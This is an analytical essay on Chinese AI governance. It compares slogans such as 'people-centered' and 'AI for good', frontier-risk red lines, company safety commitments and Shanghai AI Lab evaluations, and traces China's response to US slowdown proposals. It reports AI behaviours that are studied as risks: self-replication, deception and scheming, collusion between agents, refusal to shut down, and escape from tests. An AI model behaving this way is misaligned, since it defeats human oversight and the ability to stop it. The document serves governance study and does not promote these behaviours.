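
*Zhineng xiang shan*, literally "intelligence toward good", is much younger. Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* programme, run by one of China's largest technology companies, began in 2017, and its Chinese name, *keji xiang shan* (科技向善), has the same structure. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, says it held its first AI for Good summit that same year. China Daily reported in *China's Tencent advocates "AI for Good" at AI Everything Summit in Dubai* (2019) that a Tencent executive had put forward "AI for Good" at the conference as the company's own slogan applied to AI. The UN had by then used the English name for two years. The ITU's head at the time, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese, but that is weak evidence that the name came from China.

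Five years later *Yaowen Jiaozi*, a Shanghai magazine about language, chose *zhineng xiang shan* as one of the buzzwords of 2024. The entry, which Kankanews reprinted, gives a definition that almost any successful product would meet: AI must improve human well-being, both by driving industry and economic growth and by making society better.

### Borrowed or home-grown?

On 17 June 2019, a Chinese government expert committee issued AI principles that referred to the "common well-being of humanity". The English translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, contains neither "people-centered" nor "AI for good" (*Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, 2019). Just over a week earlier, the G20 countries, including China, had endorsed principles for "human-centered" AI that drew on the OECD's. In September 2021, the same Chinese committee published a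 set of ethical norms, the first of which included "people-centered" in CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) used both phrases together.

This sequence fits what Acharya calls grafting. Chinese drafters attached "human-centred AI", a term already circulating abroad, to a Party phrase with classical roots and nearly the same English translation. In *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, Zhu and Chen (2022) present China's part in the G20 and UNESCO principles as an expression of its "people-centered" approach. But Party drafters had used *yi ren wei ben* in policy for almost two decades, and it would probably have entered AI policy without the OECD, though foreign texts may explain when it did. "AI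 for good" has a weaker claim to be indigenous, since the UN programme and Tencent's slogan both came before its use in Chinese diplomacy.

### Individuals with rights, or a people with a government

The OECD's principles ask those who build and use AI to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. A European expert group wrote similar requirements for the EU in 2019. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the European list with principles from a Chinese committee the same year and found that the two used the same words for different aims. On fairness, the Europeans wanted to protect people from discrimination based on gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee wanted to upgrade all industries, narrow regional gaps and prevent data monopolies. The Europeans also stated what AI must do, whereas the Chinese committee asked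 developers to keep improving.

Privacy shows the difference most clearly. Both lists protect it, but Fung and Etienne write that European rules protect personal data from companies and the state, while Chinese rules protect it from companies and criminals but leave the state full access. They trace this to Confucian trust in rulers and to Europe's memory of totalitarianism. Their own evidence on Japan fits this explanation poorly, because Japan shares much of that Confucian heritage but its public has relatively little trust in its government. China's political system explains the state's access to data at least as well as Confucian trust in rulers does.

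The Chinese texts give individuals rights, mainly against whoever supplies the AI. Under the 2021 norms, providers should respect each person's right to know how their personal data is used and to consent to it, and users have the right to refuse an AI service, leave it at any time or shut it down. The norms also call on everyone to give priority to the public interest. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of several governance systems, therefore oversimplifies when it describes China's approach as putting collective well-being above individual autonomy.

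The Global AI Governance Initiative leans toward treating the "people" in people-centered AI as a collective that the state serves, rather than as individuals with rights. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that people-centered AI depends on "ensuring social security", meaning the security of society rather than pensions, and on respecting the "rights and interests of humanity", which as a whole cannot go to court. The two readings would lead to different questions if, for example, a city installed cameras that use AI to find missing children and wanted criminals. If "people" means individuals with rights, a resident can ask whether the city may scan their face at all, even if the cameras work perfectly. Under the collective reading, officials will ask whether residents are safer overall, and one person's objection counts for little.

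### Lack of access as a harm

Most Western writing on frontier AI safety is about harm caused by models or by the people who use them. Chinese officials also count lack of access to AI as a harm. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), Xi (2026) asked how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, and how to achieve "AI for all" when the divide keeps widening. He warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", an allusion to poorer countries' exclusion from earlier technologies. Three days earlier, Huan Yu Ping (2026), a pen name used in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, had written that the benefits of AI should reach the people of all countries more fully and equitably.

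There is a good case for counting this harm. If a hospital in Zambia cannot buy a diagnostic model because the seller's government forbids the export, and patients the model would have saved die, those deaths matter as much as deaths from a faulty model. But a definition of safety that covers only malfunction and misuse excludes them. The concern is not unique to China, since the governments at Bletchley also wrote about the digital divide.

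Many measures against dangerous models work by restricting access to them. If lack of access counts as a harm, a government can oppose an export control or a delay in releasing a model in the name of safety. Xi came close to this when he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above others', in the same part of the speech in which he called for AI to stay under human control. He offered no way to weigh the harm of lacking access against the harm a model could do, for instance when it could help both a hospital and a maker of biological weapons.

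### Whose control?

Besides asking that AI remain "always under human control", Xi called near the end of the speech for better measures "to forestall loss of control". The first phrase appears almost word for word in the 2021 norms, and the 2022 position paper has a close equivalent. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks the second phrase was new. She knows of no earlier time Xi mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI, although he had used the term in January about future technologies in general. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) had already reported a sharper tone in a speech he gave nine days before this one.

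Arcesati points out that "controllable" has meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The question that SCSP raised, whose control Xi has in mind, has a different answer in each text:

- In the 2021 norms it is the user, who may terminate an AI system "at any time".
- In the 2022 position paper it is largely the developer, because governments are to require research organisations to keep AI under control.
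- In Xi's speech it is mainly the state, since he wants to secure control through laws and emergency response systems.

An essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*, published two days before the speech, adds a fourth answer. In *让技术永远成为人的工具*, Wen Ping (2026), also a pen name, worries less about machines that resist shutdown than about people who stop thinking for themselves. Citing Marx, Wen Ping treats AI as a product of human labour that must not come to dominate the people who made it, and warns that people become "data nodes" if AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities and the public can neither understand nor question how. This serious criticism of automated power would apply to governments as well as companies, but the essay's discussion of accountability names only enterprises, platforms and developers.

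These kinds of control can conflict. If police use AI to flag suspects and an officer approves each flag, the officer controls the system, but the people it flags do not. Under all four answers, though, someone should be able to stop the machine. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders worry about AI's goals in the way Western safety researchers do, but a duty to keep AI stoppable does not depend on their reasons for wanting it.

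### What the phrases would forbid

Supporters of China's account see it as a broader and more widely shared idea of safety. In *Conflicting views*, an article for a China Daily think tank, the Russian scholars Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026) praise China for treating governance as necessary for AI to bring benefits and for including poorer countries through practical projects. France, which does not generally follow Beijing, committed to "AI for good" in a joint statement with China in May 2024 (China Daily's *Highlights of the four joint statements released by China and France*). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), reports that the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General endorsed "AI for good and for all" in Shanghai. The ministry merges their four speeches into one paraphrase, so this is weak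 evidence of what each of them accepted.

A phrase that requires little is easier to agree on. Wen Ping concedes that "technology for good" will remain a slogan without institutions to enforce it. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan questions Xi's promise to respect every culture by citing Taiwan, which is building a language model on traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its minorities. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

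Applying the phrases to particular conduct gives a fairer test than asking how vague they sound:

| Conduct | "People-centered" | "AI for good" | "Always under human control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses AI to cheat pensioners out of their savings | Forbids | Forbids | Allows, since people are in control |
| Police use AI to track peaceful critics, and an officer approves each step | Forbids if "people" means individuals, but may allow if it means the collective | Depends on who decides what is good | Allows |
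| A government bars sales of advanced AI to poorer countries | Unclear | Forbids, as Chinese officials read it | Allows |
| A company releases an agent that nobody can shut down | Probably forbids | Unclear if the agent does useful work | Forbids |
| A developer trains a model that it may be unable to control | Unclear | Unclear | Forbids only if the duty starts before release |

Fraud clearly violates the principles of "people-centered" AI and "AI for good", but it was already illegal. In harder cases, what the principles require depends on who interprets them, and in China that is usually the state. Xi used his own variant in the speech, *xiang shang xiang shan* (向上向善), which a bilingual version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), translates as "uplifting and good". The same phrase appears in China's 2023 rules on generative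 AI, where it describes the content that regulators want chatbots to produce. A model could therefore fall short of "good" by giving an accurate answer that the authorities dislike.

"Always under human control" permits much more abuse by people, but it forbids an agent that nobody can stop, no matter who interprets it. This makes it the most promising of the three as a basis for an international rule. It would still need details, such as how quickly a person must be able to stop a system and whether the duty covers a company's internal tests. The 2021 norms come closest to supplying these details by giving users the right to terminate an AI system at any time. A company that hid the off switch would plainly breach that right, but the committee set no penalty, and CSET notes that the committee never explained how anyone would enforce the norms.

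## How closely Chinese and Western statements on frontier risk agree

Chinese and Western experts now describe the dangers of frontier AI in very similar terms. Both write about models that could help make biological weapons, break into computer networks, deceive their testers or escape human control. They may agree on the wording, the underlying concepts or the action required, but agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others.

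Two governments that both warn of "loss of control" may mean different things by it. One may mean a chatbot that breaks its rules, and the other a system that nobody can switch off. Even if both mean a system that nobody can switch off, one may order the developer to hold the model back while the other asks only for a report. Statements can also agree while using different terms. A Chinese laboratory's "yellow line" and an American company's "capability threshold" may both mean a point at which the developer must add safeguards.

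Chinese and Western scientists agree on much of the vocabulary and many of the concepts of frontier risk, but they agree much less on what a company must do when its model turns out to be dangerous.

### The people who brought frontier risk into Chinese policy

Acharya argues that a foreign norm needs insider proponents. Frontier safety has unusually prominent ones in China. The most senior are scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the dialogues with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

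At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or mislead developers and regulators about their ability to do any of these things. Chinese and Western scientists wrote the list together.

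Yao also helps to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), with Xue Lan, a government adviser, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The association began in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI risk in the late 2010s. Invitations to Bletchley and other international forums later gave AI safety legitimacy in China.

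CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. Singer and colleagues think this suited the government, which did not have to choose one of them over the others. They found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, does not test models itself. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers, although an official from China's main planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

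Two other bodies do more of the technical work. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, co-writes risk frameworks and monitors models, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote the commentary on the CAC's website about the second version of TC260's safety framework. In China Daily's summary, Wang said the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Chinese officials already regard the first two as duties of the state, so Wang was adding the less familiar concern about human survival to established ones.

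Acharya also expects an existing institution to gain a new task or tool. CnAISDA offers little evidence of that, but CAICT offers more. In February 2026, CAICT revised a safety benchmark that had covered harmful content, attacks on models and safety in applications. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the new version keeps the older content checks and adds tests for the frontier risks of self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

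### Red lines and company pledges in 2024

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT, released safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers found that these commitments closely mirrored the ones companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier. The table compares both sets of commitments with the scientists' red lines.

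| | Beijing red lines (March 2024) | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese company commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named | Self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception | Severe risks, with examples from each company | Severe threats, in general terms |
| Threshold | Five lines, the same for everyone | Each company sets its own | Not among the main headings |
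| Test | Developers must show that a system will not cross a line | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Yes, including simulated attacks on the model |
| Duty to stop | No system may cross a line, and governments need the means to stop dangerous models | Yes, if no safeguard is enough | Not among the main headings |
| Outside check | Government registration and international audits | Outside evaluators where appropriate | Openness about models and safety measures |

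The Chinese companies' commitments are closest to the Seoul commitments on organisation and testing. Both groups of companies promised to assign people to safety, look for severe threats and tell the public about their models' capabilities. The Chinese headings also cover the security of data and infrastructure, which Chinese regulators were already concerned about. They leave out Seoul's most demanding promise, which is to abandon a model if no safeguard can make its risks acceptable. TC260's framework and China's diplomatic texts also leave this out, so the omission looks deliberate.

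Zhipu (now Z.ai) accepted that duty at Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.ai did so when they joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025. The domestic commitments require less than these three companies have promised internationally. The other Chinese companies have not made the stronger promise, unless they did so outside the Seoul commitments.

CnAISDA presented a second round of the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risk and international cooperation. DeepSeek was absent, and a change of mind about safety is only one of many possible reasons.

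### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

Also in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most detailed Chinese text on frontier risk at the time. Under the framework, assessors first ask where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm through it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. A model that can run code on the open internet may therefore need stricter treatment than an identical model on an isolated computer.

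The framework uses red lines to mark outcomes that nobody should accept and yellow lines to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer may release a model and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer must add safeguards and control how people use the model. In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls.

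The laboratory then applied this scheme to 18 models, eight Chinese and ten Western. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risks, and no model crossed a red line:

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research, in which a model secretly pursues its own aim | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
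| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | Not placed in a zone |

In the test for self-replication, an AI agent had to install a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision. The Beijing scientists wanted to make this behaviour a red line, and here a Chinese laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, tested for it. Newer models also scored gradually worse on safety against cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), concentrated on five risks, leaving out weapons and collusion, and tested ways to reduce them. The models in these results are now well behind the frontier, but the methods are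 still relevant.

The risks in the Shanghai framework closely match those in Western company frameworks. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of the company frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and several developers added manipulation, misalignment or self-replication in 2025. Western companies disagree about where to set thresholds, how often to test and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Some would pause development, while others would even delete the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives pauses in deployment and stronger information security as examples of what a threshold may trigger. As written, the Shanghai framework may differ from an American framework no more than American frameworks differ from each other.

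The bigger difference is who has agreed to follow the rules. Western companies wrote rules for their own models, while Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed theirs to developers in general. The laboratory's tests do not oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to do anything. Under the framework, Alibaba should suspend work on any model that enters the red zone, but it has not publicly promised to do so.

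### Two reports linked to the CAC

Two reports from late 2026 link frontier risk more closely to the CAC. One came out in September, shortly after the third version of TC260's framework. Sacks writes that a reader could easily mistake the report for an American or European safety memo. The dangers it describes range from attacks on energy, transport and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. It calls for evaluations before deployment, and monitoring and verification afterward.

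The World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) organises, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with a colleague from Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Contributors came from Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and European safety groups. The report states that it does not represent any country's position.

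| | Shanghai framework (2025) | Western company frameworks (as of early 2026) | September 2026 report, in Sacks's account | World Internet Conference (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named | Seven, from cyberattacks to collusion | Mostly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control of superintelligence | Crime, false information, critical systems, social effects, catastrophe |
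| Threshold | Yellow and red lines | Each company's own | None mentioned | Capability thresholds set in advance |
| Test | Separate experiments for most risks | Yes, at varying intervals | Before deployment | Before deployment if harm would be hard to reverse |
| Duty to stop | Suspend work in the red zone | Varies | None mentioned | Keep shutdown and rollback possible |
| Outside check | Laboratory tests other developers' models | Varies | Monitoring and verification | Countries coordinate their checks on safety commitments |

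The November report comes closest to combining Western testing with Chinese official priorities. It identifies crime, false information and attacks on critical systems as the most pressing dangers today. It states that experts do not yet understand well enough what could trigger a catastrophe, and so calls for preparation instead of immediate restrictions. It recommends that developers keep the option of shutting a system down, which is weaker than requiring a shutdown at a given threshold.

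The conference's previous report, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led, warned that AI might threaten "even human survival". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report's writers also criticised international testing for including only a few countries and wanted a system centred on the UN. They combined a warning familiar in the West with Chinese diplomats' long-standing preference for the UN.

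### What counting words can show

Researchers can also compare official texts by computer. The Oxford study *Exploring China's cyber sovereignty concept and artificial intelligence governance model* (Hung, 2025) used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. The program does not interpret the words, so a person has to read examples and name each topic.

Hung collected 689 texts containing terms for cyber sovereignty or AI governance from Chinese and American government websites, including articles from Chinese state media. The collection ended on 21 November 2023. He ran 18 topic models, keeping Chinese-language, English-language and American texts separate. Some models covered whole documents, and others covered only the sentences around his search terms. He then read the ten documents most closely associated with each topic.

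In the texts about the internet, Chinese officials wrote often about sovereignty and security, while American officials defended the free flow of data and criticised China's approach. The two sides disagreed less in the texts about AI, where both governments favoured cooperation and wanted to reduce risks. Chinese officials wrote more about data security, ethics and a fair say for developing countries, whereas American officials concentrated on algorithmic bias, technical standards and a role for groups outside government.

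Hung concludes that China is extending cyber sovereignty to AI, and he explains this with Acharya's concept of norm subsidiarity. China's diplomacy since then offers some support for his conclusion. His own counts support it less, because sovereignty never emerged as a topic in the Chinese AI texts. He infers it from related themes, such as national security and equality between states. Those themes may well come from cyber sovereignty, but a government could also stress them without accepting that doctrine.

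Hung's study cannot measure agreement on frontier risk, because it ended three weeks after Bletchley, before the Beijing red lines existed, but it is a useful starting point. None of the relevant AI topics he describes is specifically about loss of control, which suggests the subject was at most marginal in Chinese official writing in 2023. However, he had to discard many irrelevant topics by hand, so he could have missed a rare theme.

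Even a newer and larger study of this kind would miss important differences between rules. A program that sorts texts by vocabulary would group the hypothetical rules "A developer must withhold a model that fails this test" and "A developer need not withhold a model that fails this test" because they share almost every word, but only the first requires the developer to withhold the model. Word counts also cannot show whether anyone obeys a rule.

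They can also miss differences in concept. A program would record *shikong* in Xi's July 2026 speech as a match with Western texts on loss of control, whatever Xi meant by it. DigiChina's forum found a clue to his meaning elsewhere in the speech, where he distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones, so he might have meant flaws in the models themselves. Finding that clue required knowing how Chinese officials use those terms.

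Scoring what governments have set up is a better guide to what they require than counting words in their statements. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did better on institutions than on technical testing and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The gap between statements and working safeguards is therefore not unique to China.

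### Why the texts resemble each other

Much of the similarity in methods comes from borrowing. The Chinese companies' commitments came seven months after those made in Seoul and resemble them too closely for coincidence. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, saw the laboratory's work as a sign that Chinese researchers were converging with American and British ones on risks and methods.

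Both sides have also seen some of the same evidence. In September, AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that the hacking ability of leading models was changing how Beijing saw the danger. That month, soon after the incidents, TC260 added the risk of models attacking outside systems to its framework. If Chinese drafters had only been copying Western documents, they would have had less reason to respond so quickly. Chinese researchers also have their own evidence, since the Shanghai tests found warning signs in several models.

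A more sceptical explanation is that some Chinese texts are written mainly for foreigners. This explanation best fits CnAISDA. Its English name puts safety before development and calls it an association, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls it a research network. In 2025 it had no Chinese-language website. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, although they believe its leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

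The wish to impress foreigners cannot explain all of the agreement, however. CAICT's benchmark is for testing models, and TC260's framework is for Chinese developers and regulators, so an official with only that aim would not need to change either. Borrowing probably explains most of the early vocabulary and testing methods, and shared evidence explains more of the changes in 2026. The wish for a place in international talks helps explain why the government gave the scientists a platform before it gave them much power.

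### What Chinese companies do

Chinese companies have been slower than Chinese scientists to put these ideas into practice. In 2025, no Chinese signatory had yet fulfilled its Seoul commitments. The best evidence of change since then comes from Z.ai.

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the trained parameters that let others run it, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a two-week delay for testing and stronger safeguards. Z.ai first let chosen security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

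Three months later Z.ai and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework. It adopts the Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines, calls for developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, and recommends outside audits for the most capable models. Z.ai, a Seoul signatory, has therefore now helped to write a rule that developers should suspend such releases. But the framework is guidance for developers generally, and it does not commit Z.ai to withholding a particular model. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

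Other companies' safety practices vary widely, and the worst performers come from several countries. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. It called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". The best American companies were still ahead of DeepSeek, with Anthropic receiving the highest grade and OpenAI leading in risk assessment.

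Chinese evaluators are also publishing more results. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed an important threshold. The threshold is Concordia AI's own and does not oblige developers to stop. Z.ai, a Chinese company, delayed GLM-5.3 when its own tests found a danger, but eventually published the model. No Chinese company is publicly known to have abandoned a model because it crossed a red line.

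## China's response to American calls for a slowdown

In autumn 2026 the head of a leading American laboratory called for AI development to slow down worldwide, including in China. Chinese official texts had said less about holding back development than about any other part of the international package. Chinese officials attacked the proposal within two days. They continued to say that AI must not escape human control, but never said whether China would slow down.

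### From Amodei's essay to the December pause proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) asked developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He did not call for a halt, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

The essay also took two positions on China that were hard to reconcile. According to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, Amodei wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep its edge by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*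 (Stan, 2026) adds that Amodei asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

The two countries were already arguing about "distillation", which means extracting one model's capabilities to build them into another. Days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly.

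The first Chinese reply came on Sunday from *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper. Its editorial described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday 14 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", although Amodei does not speak for the American government. On the same day, TC260 released the third version of its safety framework, which includes reports of models that refused to shut down.

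On Tuesday a reporter asked Guo about American technology leaders' calls for a slowdown in general, and how China judged the risks. He gave a much milder answer, calling for prompt safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel.

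In December Amodei made a stronger proposal. He opposed a pause by American companies alone but supported a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China (The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026)). On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to such a pause. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not answer yes or no. Mao repeated the call for measures against loss of control and said China supported in-depth discussion of AI safety at the UN and in other multilateral forums.

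The foreign ministry's first reply was the only hostile one of the three, and the only one to a question about the essay that combined pacing with chip controls. The tone therefore seems to have depended on the controls. The ministry's position on slowing down hardly changed, because it neither accepted nor refused a slowdown in any of the replies.

### Four possible objections

Beijing might have been objecting to the claim that AI is dangerous, to slowing down, to the person proposing it, or to the export controls that came with the proposal. Distinguishing validity contestation, which denies a duty altogether, from applicatory contestation, which disputes its terms, helps to separate these objections.

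| Object of the dispute | What Chinese officials said | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that AI could escape control | Repeated it on 15 September and 8 December | Not contested, except perhaps on how soon |
| The duty to slow down | No direct answer | Unclear |
| An American company as the proposer | No country or company can solve this alone, and the UN should lead | Applicatory |
| Chip controls | Evidence of "technological hegemony" | Validity contestation of the controls, applicatory contestation of the slowdown |

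Guo's word "fearmongering" more likely refers to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead, because his next words were "confrontation and vicious competition". It could also refer to Amodei's prediction that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Even then, Guo would have been disputing how close the danger is rather than denying it, since the next day he asked for safeguards against it.

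The objection to the proposer is easier to classify. Xiao Qian, an AI governance specialist at Tsinghua University, told *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A company that would benefit from slowing its rivals may still be right about the risk, but it is a poor choice to write their rules. The ministry instead proposed a framework based on broad consensus among states. This leaves the duty to slow down intact, so the objection is applicatory. The framework could still make the duty meaningless if "broad consensus" came to mean that nobody slows down until almost every government has agreed.

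Chinese officials deny that the United States has any right to impose export controls, which is validity contestation of an American policy. The controls also affect what a slowdown would mean. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. His objection is to the terms of a slowdown and could apply even if he thought slowing down was a good idea.

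The evidence is mixed on whether China opposes a slowdown itself. No Chinese spokesperson denied that developers have a duty to slow down. Guo and Mao both wanted governments to get the degree of regulation right, which might be a polite way of saying that a pause would go too far. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because AI is a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). That reason would count against a pause no matter who shaped it.

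The December exchange partly tested how Beijing responds when a proposal addresses its objections. Amodei's new proposal was global and would have included China, and the reporter's question did not mention chips. The ministry still did not accept the proposal. But it again came from the head of an American company instead of a government or the UN, so it addressed only some of the objections. Beijing appears to have avoided the duty to slow down, but it is too early to conclude that it rejected that duty.

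### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments had been discussing AI since Trump visited Beijing in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. Both governments could easily support this because it restrained neither of them. Semafor found that even some supporters of such talks in Washington were wary of trusting China, while sceptics feared that the talks could backfire.

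The two countries have held at least one AI dialogue, on 20 September in New York, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Its spokesperson reported several points of consensus from the round, which dealt largely with tariffs and other trade matters, but announced no separate result on AI. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that follow-up work would also go through the trade consultations. The same officials therefore discuss AI safety and bargain over tariffs. They could trade concessions in one field for concessions in the other, but a trade dispute could also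 stop the safety talks.

Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports that Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi urged during the visit that AI remain under human control, so Trump's summary of the Chinese position was incomplete at best.

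CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced afterwards that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. But the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only an agreement to continue the dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other.

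Officials were still building the channel in November. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries had begun a new round of AI dialogue (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). According to the fuller account in Sputnik's Chinese edition, he said they were setting up direct channels so that either side could promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident. He did not announce a result from the new round or define a serious incident.

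A working channel would be useful even without a slowdown. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and disabled hospital computers in Chengdu, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American government. A quick warning that no human had ordered it could prevent retaliation. But the channel would be used only after something had gone wrong, and it would not require either country to test a model or hold one back.

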